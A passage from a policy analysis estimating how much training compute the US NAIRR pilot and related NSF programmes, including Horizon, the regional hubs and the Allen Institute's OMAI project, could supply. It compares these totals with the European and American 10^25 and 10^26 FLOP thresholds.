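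The other approach is to start from the machines. The A100s and H100-class chips in the systems on the January list are together equivalent to about 1,650 H100s, which could perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. NAIRR gets only part of this, because most of the computing time is allocated through ACCESS, NSF's older programme for sharing university supercomputers. ACCESS allocates 90% of Delta, according to NCSA's *Allocation Information by Resource*, and the majority of DeltaAI, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*. If NAIRR gets between a tenth and a quarter of the total across all the machines, it has 1.5 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year.

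Both methods are rough, but together they suggest about 1 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP a year before Horizon. That is 10% to 40% of the European threshold and 1% to 4% of the American one. Donations can raise the total noticeably. According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park donated one million H100-hours, which is enough for 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave a much larger figure. It estimated that the initial pilot's machines had a combined speed of 3.77 exaFLOP/s, equal to about 5,000 H100s. (At 989 teraFLOP/s per H100, it would be 3,800. The 5,000 fits a slower version of the chip.) In September 2026, Granted repeated the 3.77 figure as NSF's own estimate of current capacity. But the estimate covers about 29,000 GPUs, of which about 27,600 must have been Summit's. Without Summit, about 0.3 exaFLOP/s remains. CSET also noted that the figure assumes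 full utilization and that several of the machines also do non-AI work.

Horizon makes the biggest difference. In a year, it could perform 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times as much as all the machines on the January list combined. If NAIRR received a tenth of that, its yearly total would rise to 1.0–1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold.

### Why one run can't use the whole total

Even if NSF gave all of NAIRR's hours for a year to a single model, most of those hours would be of little use.

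The chips are too different to combine in one training run. V100s have no hardware for BF16, and the Cerebras and Intel systems need their own versions of the training software. Some of the donations are credits for using models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and those credits can't be used to train a new model.

The H100-class chips are at least similar, but they are spread across five sites from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Working as one machine, the 1,360 chips on the January list would need 287 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Linking them would raise the same problems as linking Europe's AI Factories, and the machines are even smaller. Even with every chip in use, the biggest site, Vista, could do only 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the year that a NAIRR project may last, and NAIRR shares that machine with other programmes.

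Stopping the other projects would also defeat the purpose of NAIRR, which is to give many researchers access to AI computing. At the reference rate, one run to 10^25 FLOP takes as many H100-hours as 4,700 grants the size of Florida State's, or about 13 years of awards at the current pace.

### Plans to enlarge NAIRR

The original plan was much bigger than the pilot. In January 2023, the task force that designed NAIRR proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. If half of that went to computing at today's specialist cloud prices, it would buy 62 to 108 million H100-hours a year, enough for 0.7 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. One run could then reach the American threshold in about a year if it used nearly all of that computing time. Congress has never provided money on that scale. The CREATE AI Act, a 2023 bill that its sponsors reintroduced in 2025, would establish NAIRR in law but would not by itself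 provide money for chips.

NSF's newest programme has $100 million for regional hubs and will support 10 at first, according to Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. The grants pay for coordination and training, and the hubs' members have to bring their own computers, according to Granted. If the full $100 million were spent on computing at specialist cloud prices, it would buy 29 to 50 million H100-hours, or 3 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP per hub when split among the 10 hubs. The hubs will probably give more people access to NAIRR but not make a single large run more feasible.

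NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the operations centre is still working out how a permanent NAIRR will function. If NSF moved the ACCESS share of the machines to NAIRR, the programme's total could grow several times over without any new chips. The largest possible run would stay the same size, because it depends on the largest machine.

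### An open model from the Allen Institute for AI

NSF is also funding one group to build large models, which is closer to what a run to 10^25 FLOP requires. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, leads the project, called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). NSF says it is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The models will be fully open and designed for scientific research.

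Spending the whole $152 million on renting H100s from specialist companies would buy 43 to 76 million GPU-hours, enough for 4.6 to 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the European threshold but below the American one. The real figure will be lower because the project also has to pay its staff, run experiments and train more than one model.

Nvidia's contribution may come as hardware. At the prices Europe's AI Factories paid, $77 million would buy roughly 800 to 1,800 Blackwell GPUs. If used for nothing else, these GPUs would take three to seven months to reach 10^25 FLOP and two and a half to six years to reach 10^26.

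Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be a large step for the institute. OLMo 2 32B, an open language model it released in March 2025, has 32 billion parameters and took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train on about 6 trillion tokens. A model at the threshold would need eight or nine times as much compute. OMAI could afford that if it put perhaps a fifth of its budget into a single run, but a team relying on NAIRR would need a grant about 25 times as large as CREDIT's.
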